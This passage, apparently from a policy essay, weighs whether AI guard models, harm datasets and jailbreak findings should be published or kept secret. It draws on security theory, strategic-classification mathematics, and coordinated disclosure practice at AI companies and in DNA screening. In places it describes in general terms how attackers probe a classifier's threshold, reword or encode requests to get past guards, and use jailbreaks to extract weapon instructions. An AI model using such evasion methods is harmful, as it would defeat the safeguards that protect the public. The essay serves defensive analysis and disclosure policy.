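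A platform that runs its own copy of the weights avoids this dependence, and its users' messages needn't leave its servers. Gated access can't easily match either advantage, and its entry requirements favour larger organisations. OpenAI requires users of its image classifier to be able to review and report abuse. The material justifies that, but similar requirements for a tool that detects insults would mostly keep out hobbyists.

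### Does public data lead to better guards?

Published attacks help defenders most when attackers reuse them. *Rapid Response* (2024) tested ways to update defences after seeing a few examples of a jailbreak. A language model wrote variations on the examples, and in one approach the researchers retrained Llama Guard 2 on these variations and harmless queries. They then reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, so the guard couldn't improve just by blocking more queries. Several approaches substantially reduced the success of further attacks using the same strategies, and more examples generally helped.

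Defenders can sometimes use published attacks without retraining anything. *GuardrailAgent* compares new prompts with known attacks, and it caught every prompt built on two widely copied jailbreak templates. Publication has probably made those templates nearly useless against a well-maintained system, though many systems aren't well maintained.

It is harder to show that public data helps against new kinds of attack. The first version of the detector in *GuardNet* (2026) did well on data like its training examples but had an F1 of only 0.46 on a public dataset it hadn't seen. Its developers added data in more languages, with more attack techniques and subtler wording, and later included harmless instructions that resemble attacks. They credit this diversity with making later versions generalise better. A language model generated some of the new data and may have repeated publicly known attacks,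 so the developers also tested the detector on 200 prompts from a separate benchmark.

*RSafe* (2025) uses a stricter design, training a guard on about 10,000 public examples from six datasets and testing its robustness on a seventh, the test portion of WildGuardMix. This rules out simple memorisation of one dataset's style, but the seventh dataset may still contain the kinds of attack the guard saw in training. A more convincing test would train the same guard with and without public data, then try both versions on attacks people invented afterwards.

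Defenders benefit only if they use what others publish. *TRACE* found in August 2026 that existing guards still had trouble with requests disguised by simple, long-known encodings. Public data can also spread errors. Classifiers trained on the five Twitter datasets were likely to inherit their bias against African American English.

Defenders would still get most of the benefit of new attacks if access to them were restricted. Someone who discovers a jailbreak can send it to the main guard developers, who can retrain before it spreads. But it is hard to decide who counts as a developer. If a few large companies share attacks only with each other, their guards improve while those from smaller projects stay vulnerable, and attackers can concentrate on platforms that use the weaker guards.

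General training data, by contrast, has uses its publisher can't predict. The multilingual PolyGuardMix, for example, can help platforms that an English-speaking gatekeeper for WildGuardMix might never have considered. Collections of ordinary harmful requests give attackers very little, so vetting everyone who applies for them seems hard to justify.

### Can users contest decisions more easily?

Publishing a classifier's weights rarely helps a user whose post a platform has removed. To reproduce the decision, the user would also need to know which version the platform ran, what threshold it used and what policy it applied. A platform that disclosed all this would also let spammers check in advance whether their posts would be removed.

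The user would get more help from a notice that names the rule, gives a reason for the decision and identifies a person who can reverse it. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites research finding that toxicity tools on civic platforms often lack clear explanations. Coop includes a way to handle appeals, and a platform can offer appeals even if it keeps its classifier private.

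Even a wrong reason can help someone appeal. A malaria researcher who sees the label "Sexual Content" can reply that the work isn't sexual, whereas there is nothing specific to dispute in a score of 0.83. gpt-oss-safeguard returns its reasoning to the platform, which decides whether to show it to the user.

Users who can read the rules can also argue for changing them. ShieldGemma classifies content against a written policy, so Chance and Chang were able to add a statement that reclaimed slurs are not violations. This raised its F1 at identifying friendly uses from 0.45 to 0.64. But its violation scores also fell for hostile uses, by an average of 0.06 compared with 0.13 for friendly ones, so the change would let some real abuse through. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, as tested, could not be changed this way. A platform could publish its policy and accept proposals like this without publishing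 any model.

A user who appeals one deleted post can't tell whether the classifier is biased against a dialect, because showing that takes hundreds of comparable posts and access to the classifier. If the owner gives access only to universities and large companies, a community group that suspects bias has to persuade one of them to investigate.

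## When does publication help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a classifier lets outsiders find its faults and lets attackers practise against it. Cryptographers, lawyers and economists have tried to work out when the benefit outweighs the risk. They disagree mainly about how attackers learn and whether defenders can fix what outsiders find.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers, including that a cipher shouldn't have to be secret, so that it wouldn't matter if the enemy captured it. Cryptographers now understand Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a cipher should be safe even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

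Modern ciphers meet this standard. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, so an attacker who knew the whole design and tried a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner can generate a new one at once.

Keys make better secrets than designs for two reasons, according to *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. People can use different keys in different places, which limits the damage from a leak, and they can calculate how hard a random key is to guess, but not how long an attacker will take to work out a hidden design. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences in machine learning, similarly says that any secret a defence relies on should be easy to replace, and that an attacker shouldn't be able to extract any of it by querying the system.

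The learned boundary between what a classifier flags and what it passes is hard to replace and hard to keep secret. Replacing it requires retraining, and the new version may make many of the same mistakes. Anyone who sees a verdict also learns something about where the boundary lies.

A cipher still works when the enemy knows its design, because the key stays secret. A classifier has no separate key, so someone who knows its boundary can look for harmful items that it labels as safe. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore gives the owner a good reason not to rely on secrecy, but it doesn't show that publishing the boundary is safe. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) argues that AI developers should learn from the openness of computer security. It accepts that hiding a design can make attacks harder, but objects to secrecy as the main protection.

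*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes transforming each input with a secret key before classifying it. For example, each self-driving car could have its own key, so an attack tuned to one car might fail on another. This could help against tiny changes to pixels, but it would probably do less against rewording, because a coded phrase that a language model can't decode is still obscure after the transformation.

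The threshold and the written policy are the closest equivalents to a cryptographic key in current guard models, and an operator can change either in minutes. But an attacker who can query the system can find the threshold with about ten well-chosen tests and guess much of the policy from the platform's public rules.

### Swire's matrix

Computer security experts say that "there is no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tried to explain how both could be right. He divided disclosures into four cases, based on how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders.

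| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military secrets | Information sharing |

In Swire's matrix, a classifier's error rates for different groups of people belong under open source, because customers need them and attackers can do little with them. Lists of image fingerprints are closer to military secrets. One more collection of ordinary harmful requests probably belongs in the public domain, because attackers and defenders both have plenty already. The weights of a good guard model fall under information sharing, because publishing them would help both sides a lot. This is the hardest case, and the matrix can't settle it because Swire ranked the help to each side only as high or low, as Shostack points out in *Swire on Disclosure*.

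Swire's main contribution was to explain why secrecy protects some things better than others. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may fall in, but the next one walks around it, especially if the first has told everyone where it is. The owner can dig new pits and fill in old ones between attacks, so the trespassers' knowledge goes out of date. By contrast, a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it exists.

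Secrecy therefore helps little where attackers can probe easily and repeatedly. Swire thought this was true of firewalls, encryption and software sold to the public. A filter that visibly blocks a sender's message is like the pit, and retraining it is like moving the pit. A classifier that sends posts to a reviewer without alerting the sender is more like the camera.

The risk of probing a classifier also depends on what it detects. A failed test against a detector of child abuse images can lead to a police report, so the workings of such a detector are likely to stay secret much longer than those of a spam filter.

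*Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel, 2004), a message to a security mailing list, records an objection that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always possible when the program runs on someone else's system. Similarly, an attacker can run a classifier with published weights as many times as necessary, but the owner of a hosted classifier can cut off the attacker's access.

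It is difficult to measure how much publication helps each side. Swire used L for the amount that attackers learn from each attack, and agreed in a comment quoted by Shostack (2004) that L is often hard to estimate. Swire and Shostack also discussed whether attackers need complete information. An investor needs better information than everyone else to beat the stock market, but a hacker may need only enough to find one method that works. The same is true of someone trying to evade a classifier, so even a rough copy may be enough.

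Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use a system and nobody can contact only the friendly ones or order them to install a fix. Small forums that download an open-weight safety classifier fit this description. Meta can't privately warn everyone who runs Llama Guard about a weakness, because it doesn't know who they all are. But Anthropic can repair its own classifier without telling anyone. Publishing a classifier's weights therefore increases the need to publish its faults.

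A company's decision to keep a classifier private is poor evidence that secrecy improves security, since the company may be doing so just because competitors would copy it. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats the effects of disclosure on security and on competition as largely separate questions.

### Who finds the flaws first?

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) states that experience in computer security "strongly suggests" that security through obscurity will not work for AI. Security researchers long based this view on experience rather than formal analysis. Park and Park (2026) provide the first game-theoretic model of the argument in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*.

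In their simplest version, two hackers each choose between an open system and a closed one. A good hacker who finds a flaw first reports it, and a bad one exploits it. Examining the open system is free, while examining the closed one costs k. The hackers have the same range of skills, but bad hackers earn more from success. A hacker chooses the closed system if:

V × (P(closed) − P(open)) > k

V is the hacker's reward for finding the flaw first, and P is the chance of doing so in each system. Suppose the closed system attracts fewer hackers, so a particular hacker's P is 60% there and 40% in the open system. Switching to the closed system has a cost, k, of 3. A good hacker with a V of 10 would raise their expected reward by 2 if they switched, which is less than k, so they stay with the open system. A bad hacker with a V of 50 would raise theirs by 10, so they switch.

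Secrecy therefore discourages good hackers more than bad ones. Park and Park show that if there are enough hackers, bad ones are more likely to be first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. This holds for several systems of different value if bad hackers are sufficiently more likely than good ones to expect very large rewards.

The result is useful for flaws that someone can find once and fix, such as a programming error in moderation software or perhaps a badly labelled training set. Experts outside Microsoft took seventeen years to publish a description of PhotoDNA's design, which is the sort of delay this model would predict.

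Publication helps defenders less when the weakness is in a classifier's learned boundary, because a well-intentioned hacker's report of one evasion may not stop the next attack. For example, Jian and colleagues' attack worked about as well after retraining as before. In such cases, the number of remaining evasions matters more than who found the first one.

### When does knowledge favour defence?

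The other influential framework came out of an argument over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and reviews. OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers commonly warn a software maker privately before publishing a flaw. Critics also borrowed from computer security, arguing that attackers could build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

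Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides had borrowed too quickly. They listed the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. The right-hand column below applies them to a guard model's weights.

| Factor | Publication looks better when | Weights of a guard model |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers would have anyway | They would soon get the same knowledge | They can use other public guards, but these make somewhat different mistakes |
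| Attackers' ability to use it | It takes rare skills or equipment | Anyone who can run the model can test messages on it |
| What defenders would have anyway | They couldn't have produced it themselves | Small platforms couldn't, but large companies could |
| People available to work on a fix | Many outsiders will help | Researchers do audit open guards, sometimes within days |
| Whether a good fix exists | A small change removes the weakness | Retraining helps with known tricks but less with new ones |
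| Cost of spreading the fix | One owner can update everything | Each operator has to install the new version |

The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves. For a guard model, the zone probably excludes a well-funded government team, which could train its own classifiers, and people who can't run a model at all. AI tools may since have widened the zone by helping less skilled people. Park and Park note that such tools already let more people search for software flaws.

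Shevlane and Dafoe reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is also a good test of the claim that one more harm dataset makes no difference.

Most of these factors favor disclosing software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following the customs of computer security.

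Misuse of AI is often more like the lock problem because it exploits ordinary human habits. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising colleagues by voice, and checking every call for synthetic speech would be expensive and intrusive.

In the paper's strongest contrast, publishing a centrifuge design in the 1960s would have helped a country make material for nuclear weapons but wouldn't have helped anyone build a better shelter. Publishing some harm datasets would also help attackers more than defenders. A developer can train a classifier to recognise requests for a dangerous recipe without publishing the recipe.

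Shevlane and Dafoe also argue directly against releasing detection systems freely. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, and a detector for its articles. When they used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many such articles. An attacker with the detector could do the same filtering.

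They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. But they were mainly discussing research that attackers could use directly, such as text generators. A guard model is itself a defence, so publishing it has a larger benefit to weigh against the risk. The owner of a hosted guard can also update it for everyone at once. Publishing a guard model therefore seems to favour defenders less than publishing a software flaw does, but more than publishing GPT-2 did.

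*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends a compromise that fits both frameworks fairly well. Developers would publish a system's design, evaluation methods and broad hazards, but share filter thresholds and bypass methods only through trusted channels. Withholding working bypasses seems more valuable than withholding thresholds, which attackers can often find by testing.

### Strategic classification

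Economists and computer scientists take a more mathematical approach to whether a rule should be secret. They study strategic classification, in which the subjects of a classifier change their features to get a better result. In the usual example, applicants for a bank loan open extra credit cards to look more reliable.

Suppose that only people with a credit score of 600 or more will repay, and that anyone can add up to 50 points through tricks that don't affect whether they repay. If a bank sets the pass mark at 600, it will lend to people whose real score is as low as 550. If it instead sets the mark at 650 and publishes it, people who really score between 600 and 649 will use the tricks to reach it, while those below 600 can't. The bank then makes no mistakes, although some good applicants have to waste effort on tricks.

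Now suppose the bank hides the pass mark, and applicants guess that it is 640. Good applicants with scores from 600 to 639 raise them to 640 and fail. Those with scores from 640 to 649 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. The bank would have accepted all of them under the published rule. A guess of 649 would have the same result, so being wrong by one point can change the decision for everyone in a 50-point range.

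### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as the increase in the error rate when the decision-maker hides the rule:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the real rule and f̂ is people's estimate of it. The first term is the error rate when people respond to their estimate, and the second is the error rate when they respond to the real rule. If 20% of applicants score from 600 to 649, the bank's error rate rises from zero to 20%, so the price of opacity is 20 percentage points.

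Ghalme and colleagues use E for the set of people who get a different decision because the rule is hidden. They prove that hiding the rule increases errors if:

P(E) > 2 × err(f, f)

Hiding a rule is certain to raise the error rate if it changes the decision for a share of people more than twice the error rate under the published rule. Suppose the published rule is wrong for 3% of people and hiding it changes the decision for 10%. At most 3% can be corrections of existing errors, so at least 7% must be new errors, and the error rate rises by at least four percentage points. Hiding the rule can also raise the error rate when this condition isn't met, and in some cases it can lower the error rate.

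One experiment tested how hiding a classifier's rule affects its accuracy, using 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. Simulated applicants inferred the rule from other people's results. Hiding it reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points when applicants saw few results, and by about four points when they saw 4,096. Applicants with few connections on the site were more likely to guess badly, so secrecy was also unfair to them.

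Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a classifier's rule can only turn acceptances into rejections. When a bank hides its rule, many of the people newly rejected are good customers. A guard model accepts content by letting it pass, so the people newly blocked may include both attackers and honest users trying to reword a blocked request.

If hiding a guard's rule blocks another 100 requests, of which 70 are harmless and 30 harmful, it adds 70 errors and removes 30. If 30 are harmless and 70 harmful, it removes 40 more errors than it adds. If all 100 are harmful, hiding the rule only reduces errors, because each of those requests would otherwise have been wrongly allowed.

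### What if people learn from old rules?

A decision-maker might hope that changing its rule often will keep people unsure of the current one. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied a setting where people can't see the current rule but know the earlier ones. Each person responds to a weighted average of those earlier rules, in which the most recent has a relative weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on.

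The number γ, between 0 and 1, describes how long people remember old rules. When there have been many rules, the most recent one counts for about half of the average if γ is 0.5, but only about a tenth if γ is 0.9.

Shao and colleagues show that hiding the rule can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by:

1 / (1 − γ)

The multiplier is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9, partly because people with long memories respond slowly to a new rule. If γ is 0.9, a new rule has to be in place for about seven rounds before it makes up half of their estimate. Until then, many of them are still trying to satisfy old rules. In other cases, the multiplier is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can alter to look the same, because the decision-maker can't tell which profile a person started with.

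These are limits on the worst case, so a factor of ten doesn't mean a typical bank would make ten times as many mistakes. The results also cover only decision-makers that choose their rules without randomness.

Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024), in *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, found that openness can also help in a model where the decision-maker draws each rule at random from a set. The decision-maker's average performance can approach that of the best fixed rule if people see the drawn rule before responding, but may never do so if they know only the probabilities. Honest applicants and the decision-maker both benefit when the applicants know what to aim for.

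### Do attackers behave like loan applicants?

These models don't describe determined attackers well. The bank could set a safe pass mark because it knew nobody could add more than 50 points. The owner of a guard model can't assume such a limit, because attackers can invent new slang, use another language or split a request into harmless-looking parts.

If professional fraudsters can add 200 points instead of 50, all those who start at 450 or above can reach the published mark of 650. If the bank hid the mark, some of them would guess too low and fail. Raising it to 800 would keep out fraudsters who start below 600, but would also exclude good applicants who start below 750 and can add only 50 points. The bank would then have a reason to keep the mark secret, at least if fraudsters couldn't keep trying.

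Another difference is that the people in these models respond once, while an attacker whose message fails can alter it and send it again. Repeated attempts gradually remove the protection that secrecy gave, as Swire would expect. Shao and colleagues also assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly, but moderators don't have such a rule because people disagree about what counts as harmful.

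The models fit honest users better. A biologist whose legitimate question triggers a filter may well reword it, and a clear account of what the filter blocks could help them do so successfully. This is a good argument for publishing the policy but a much weaker one for publishing the weights, because few biologists would know how to use them.

### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation can show what the decision to publish depends on. Suppose some harmful attempts are ordinary, from people who don't try to evade the classifier, and the rest are adaptive, from attackers who change their methods in response to it. Publication lets outsiders improve the classifier against ordinary attempts but makes evasion easier for adaptive attackers. The numbers below are invented, and the false alarm rate stays the same.

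| | Closed: miss rate | Closed: misses | Open: miss rate | Open: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 ordinary attempts | 20% | 1,900 | 12% | 1,140 |
| 500 adaptive attempts | 60% | 300 | 75% | 375 |
| All 10,000 attempts | 22% | 2,200 | About 15.2% | 1,515 |

Publication prevents 760 ordinary misses and causes 75 adaptive ones. If adaptive attempts make up a share a of the total, the overall miss rates are:

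closed = 0.20(1 − a) + 0.60a = 0.20 + 0.40a

open = 0.12(1 − a) + 0.75a = 0.12 + 0.63a

They are equal when a = 0.08 / 0.23, or about 35%. Below that share, publication reduces the total number of misses.

But some misses do far more harm than others. Suppose that each missed adaptive attempt does w times as much harm as a missed ordinary one. Publication then reduces total harm only if:

0.08(1 − a) > 0.15aw

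If 5% of attempts are adaptive, the two sides are equal when w is about 10. The table shows how quickly the break-even share falls as adaptive attempts become more harmful.

| Harm of an adaptive miss compared with an ordinary one | Break-even share of adaptive attempts |
|---|---|
| The same | 35% |
| 10 times | 5% |
| 100 times | 0.5% |
| 1,000 times | 0.05% |

A forum that filters insults might reasonably set w close to 1, since a disguised insult does about as much harm as a plain one. A company that filters requests about biological weapons might set it in the thousands, because the people who work hardest to get past the filter may be the most dangerous. The forum should therefore publish its filter, while the company should not, even if both filters have the same miss rates.

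Publication could also change the share of adaptive attempts, for instance if someone uses the weights to build an evasion tool that anyone can run. In the example, the open classifier loses its whole advantage if publication raises this share from 5% to about 16%, even when all misses are equally harmful.

Attackers can use the weights on the day of release, while improvements may take months. If adaptive misses rise to 75% at once and ordinary misses stay at 20% until the improvements arrive, the overall miss rate rises from 22% to 22.75%, then falls to about 15.2%. If all misses count equally, each month with the improved classifier offsets the added misses from about nine months of waiting, but a catastrophic miss during the wait could outweigh that gain.

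Researchers have measured miss rates for many guards on fixed test sets, and some have measured how well attacks transfer between classifiers. Nobody seems to have measured what share of attempts on a real platform are adaptive, or how much publication reduces ordinary misses and increases adaptive ones. Estimates of relative harm are also mostly guesswork. A developer could begin to fill these gaps by recording confirmed misses before and after a release and comparing them with those of a similar classifier that stayed private. The developer would have to count content that users reported or reviewers found independently, because the classifier's own logs leave out the attempts it missed.

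## What do disclosure norms ask of those who publish?

Someone who finds a weakness in a classifier has to decide whom to tell, how much to say and when. The standard practice in software security is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the maker a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. AI researchers have begun to copy this procedure, but it suits some classifiers much better than others.

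### How coordinated disclosure works

The best-known go-between is the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, which has taken reports of software flaws since 1988. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes its process. A researcher reports a flaw in confidence, and CERT/CC helps every company whose products contain it to prepare a fix. Everyone keeps the details private until the fixes are available, a period known as an embargo. CERT/CC then publishes an advisory, and the researcher can publish too. Embargoes traditionally lasted a few months. Researchers could still tell other affected companies in private, and no company could suppress a finding because none owned it.

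The procedure needs both an embargo and a deadline. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of discovering an unpublished flaw, and the company can fix it in three months. With an embargo, the chance that attackers find the flaw before the fix is about 14%. If the researcher publishes at once, attackers have the flaw for the full three months. But if the company faces no deadline and takes a year, the chance rises to 46%.

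The percentages are invented, and the argument assumes that deadlines make companies work faster. There is very little evidence on whether they do for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that outsiders can't see how quickly AI companies respond to reports, and they want someone to publish how long fixes take for each model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's best example of outside pressure concerns Claude Fable 5. The US government reportedly suspended access to the model within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak that made it help with cyberattacks. Anthropic then opened an unusually permissive channel for reporting such jailbreaks, while its programme for biological and chemical weapons remained tightly restricted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think external pressure explains the difference. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also consider a leaked biological jailbreak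 more dangerous than a leaked cyber one.

### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

The table shows the position in August 2026, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it.

| Company and type of jailbreak | Who can report | Can the researcher publish later? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyberattacks with Fable 5 | Anyone | Yes, after agreeing the timing |
| Anthropic, weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
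| OpenAI, weapons of mass destruction | Accepted applicants | A secrecy agreement covers all findings |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Their programmes for reporting flaws exclude jailbreaks | No agreed procedure |

Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It tells people to use the feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a method and no promise of a reply. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, gives an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that worked on many kinds of harmful request, and he received only an automated response. His report included partly redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon.

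Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to accept reports all year round, publish the standard they use to judge severity and limit secrecy agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts. Under these limits, researchers could describe their work in general terms once a fix was in place or a set period had passed. They want an independent body to eventually receive reports, tell all the affected companies at once and set the embargo. In July 2026, university researchers released a first step towards this, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

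Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of these companies, and Barton-Cooper's own report was ignored, so neither is neutral. Still, a researcher who can't safely report a jailbreak has two bad options, staying silent or publishing it while it still works.

### Why classifiers are harder to fix

Unlike most programming errors, a classifier's weakness is a matter of degree. Suppose a guard misses 40% of harmful requests written in a certain style, and retraining reduces this to 15% while raising the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. It isn't obvious whether the developer has fixed the flaw, or therefore when the embargo should end. Lowering the threshold for flagging requests could have produced some of the same improvement. A useful report of a fix would therefore give the miss rate before and after at the same false alarm rate, on examples the developer didn't use for retraining.

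Many classifiers may also share the weakness. Jian and colleagues' rewritten posts, described earlier, often got past models from three companies. A researcher who finds something similar should tell every affected developer, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that current secrecy agreements don't clearly allow someone who has reported a jailbreak to one company to report it to another.

Telling more people also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently had a 2% chance of leaking the details (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with five recipients and 45% with 30. A coordinator can reduce the risk by sending most recipients only what they need to make a fix, such as training examples or a general description, and sharing the working method with only a few.

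Open weights create a further problem because each operator has to install the developer's fix. When the researcher publishes the flaw, attackers learn how to get past every copy still running the old version.

A longer embargo helps only if operators upgrade during it, and they have little reason to hurry if nobody may tell them what is wrong. The developer could announce early, without details, that an important update is coming, and describe the weakness in general terms some weeks after release. The working examples could stay private for much longer, since operators can decide to upgrade without them.

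### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

The industry consortium MLCommons has one of the most detailed written policies on disclosure. It adopted the policy for its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, released in October 2026, which tests how much known jailbreaks weaken language models' safeguards. Maple and colleagues argue that ordinary vulnerability disclosure doesn't quite fit a benchmark, because a benchmark publicly compares many products instead of reporting one defect in one product.

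The team chose 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 types of hazard, and submitted them to eight open-weight models. It then altered the prompts with known jailbreak techniques and submitted them again. The main result is the difference between the two rounds:

resilience gap = safe-response rate before the attacks − safe-response rate under attack

Across all eight models, the share of safe responses fell from 88.92% to 81.35% under attack, a resilience gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five larger models gave slightly more safe responses under attack than before, which may mean that they resisted the attacks, failed to understand them or gave answers that the automated judge misclassified.

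| | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Broad categories and how the team selected them | Prompts, templates, code and the particular attacks used |
| Judge | Stages, scoring rubric, rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and thresholds |
| Results for each model | Overall grade and resilience gap | Results by type of hazard and by type of attack |
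| Results pooled across models | By type of hazard and by type of attack | The individual responses and scores behind them |

The published rubric scores each response from 0 to 2 on two scales, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale counts as a violation, so a developer can learn exactly what MLCommons considers unsafe. Without the judge itself, though, the developer can't keep adjusting a model until the judge passes it. The discussion of spoiled tests covers the problem of such repeated adjustment.

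### Judging by the worst realistic harm

MLCommons treats every release as irreversible, because nobody can recall published results, and judges each item by the worst harm that could realistically follow from publishing it. For each type of hazard, Maple and colleagues considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content has any lawful use. They also asked who was likely to act on the content and whether attackers mainly lack information or materials.

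MLCommons's rule can lead to different decisions from a calculation of average harm. Suppose publishing one file would certainly cause 20 units of harm, while publishing another has a 1% chance of causing 1,000 units and otherwise causes none. The second file has the lower average harm, 10 units, but a much worse possible outcome, so the rule would put it under tighter control.

How the policy applies depends heavily on which outcomes count as realistic. One can imagine a catastrophe that starts with almost any document, and the policy sets no threshold for how unlikely an outcome must be to be disregarded. It also leaves out the benefits of publishing, so MLCommons has to consider those separately.

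MLCommons now expects to publish each model's results on child sexual exploitation in a later version, even though such content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised that organisations fighting this abuse would benefit from knowing how each model performed. For weapons of mass destruction, where attackers' main obstacle is a lack of specialised knowledge, MLCommons doesn't expect to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models.

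### Why the detailed results stayed private

The October release omitted each model's results for each of the 11 hazards, including mild ones such as defamation, because of concerns about accuracy. A member organisation had suggested that MLCommons publish such sensitive results only with margins of error, and Maple and colleagues accepted this condition but couldn't yet meet it.

The small sample is one obstacle. If a model gives unsafe answers to about 10% of 24 prompts, the 95% margin of error is roughly 12 percentage points either way. Even the pooled results include few unsafe answers before the attacks. The eight models gave 192 answers to the unaltered prompts about violent crime, and the published rate of 1.56% means the judge rated three of them unsafe.

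The judge's own errors are a bigger obstacle. When people checked 859 responses, the judge had passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If m is its miss rate, f its false alarm rate and v the true share of unsafe responses, the share it flags should be:

flagged = (1 − m)v + f(1 − v)

With these error rates, the judge would flag 37.9% of responses even if all were safe. In the benchmark, it flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack, and 35.7% for the most successful category of attack. So its false alarm rate must have been much lower in the benchmark than in the check. The 859 responses came from only 15 original prompts and may have included more borderline cases. Maple and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may vary between models, hazards and attacks, and that readers shouldn't treat the unsafe-response rates as precise.

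Outsiders can spot this problem because MLCommons published the error rates, which don't help attackers. But the attack code is private, so readers had to rely on MLCommons to find and report another problem. After the tests, the team noticed that one attack had used a version of Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and that the same model was one of the eight being tested. This may have made the model look weaker than it is. MLCommons kept the result, disclosed the overlap and estimated that it wouldn't change the model's grade.

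Access for authorised reviewers is supposed to make up for this. So far, a member organisation has reviewed how the team implemented the attacks. That is better than no review, but a consortium member isn't fully independent. The policy would be more convincing if MLCommons published who applied for access, whom it refused and what the reviewers found.

MLCommons also gave the models' developers 14 days' notice. This was enough time to check a result or prepare a statement, but hardly enough to retrain, test and release a large model. The short notice is easier to defend than it would be for a new jailbreak, because MLCommons used only techniques that others had already described. A developer could decline publication only if the model's licence prohibited benchmarking, and none of the eight licences did.

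### Fixing DNA screening before publishing

The clearest example of fixes before publication comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested the sequence of a toxin or a dangerous virus. The software does the same job as a safety classifier and can also miss harmful items that differ from known examples.

In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft investigated whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins that screening software wouldn't recognise. Horvitz reports in *The Paraphrase Project* that the software couldn't reliably detect these versions. The study took place on computers, so it didn't show that the altered proteins would work.

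Horvitz and Wittmann first took the problem to the people who could fix it. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, they worked with the leaders of two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and then brought in makers of screening software. They asked Microsoft's security staff how software companies handle undisclosed flaws and modelled their response on that of computer emergency response teams. The group also had to decide who else could safely know. One member, Jake Beal, argued that they gained little by keeping the secret from people who could repeat the experiment within hours, but also had no reason to share it with everyone else.

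The work stayed confidential for ten months. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that DNA suppliers around the world received the resulting patch. *Science* published the findings on 2 October 2025, almost two years after Wittmann and Horvitz's first technical report. By the time they were published, updated tools were much better at detecting the altered proteins most likely to work.

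*Science* rejected the first version because the description was too vague for others to reproduce the study (The Tech, 2025). Horvitz wasn't surprised, since the description was deliberately vague to prevent some people from reproducing it. The solution was tiered access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and software and decides what each applicant may see.

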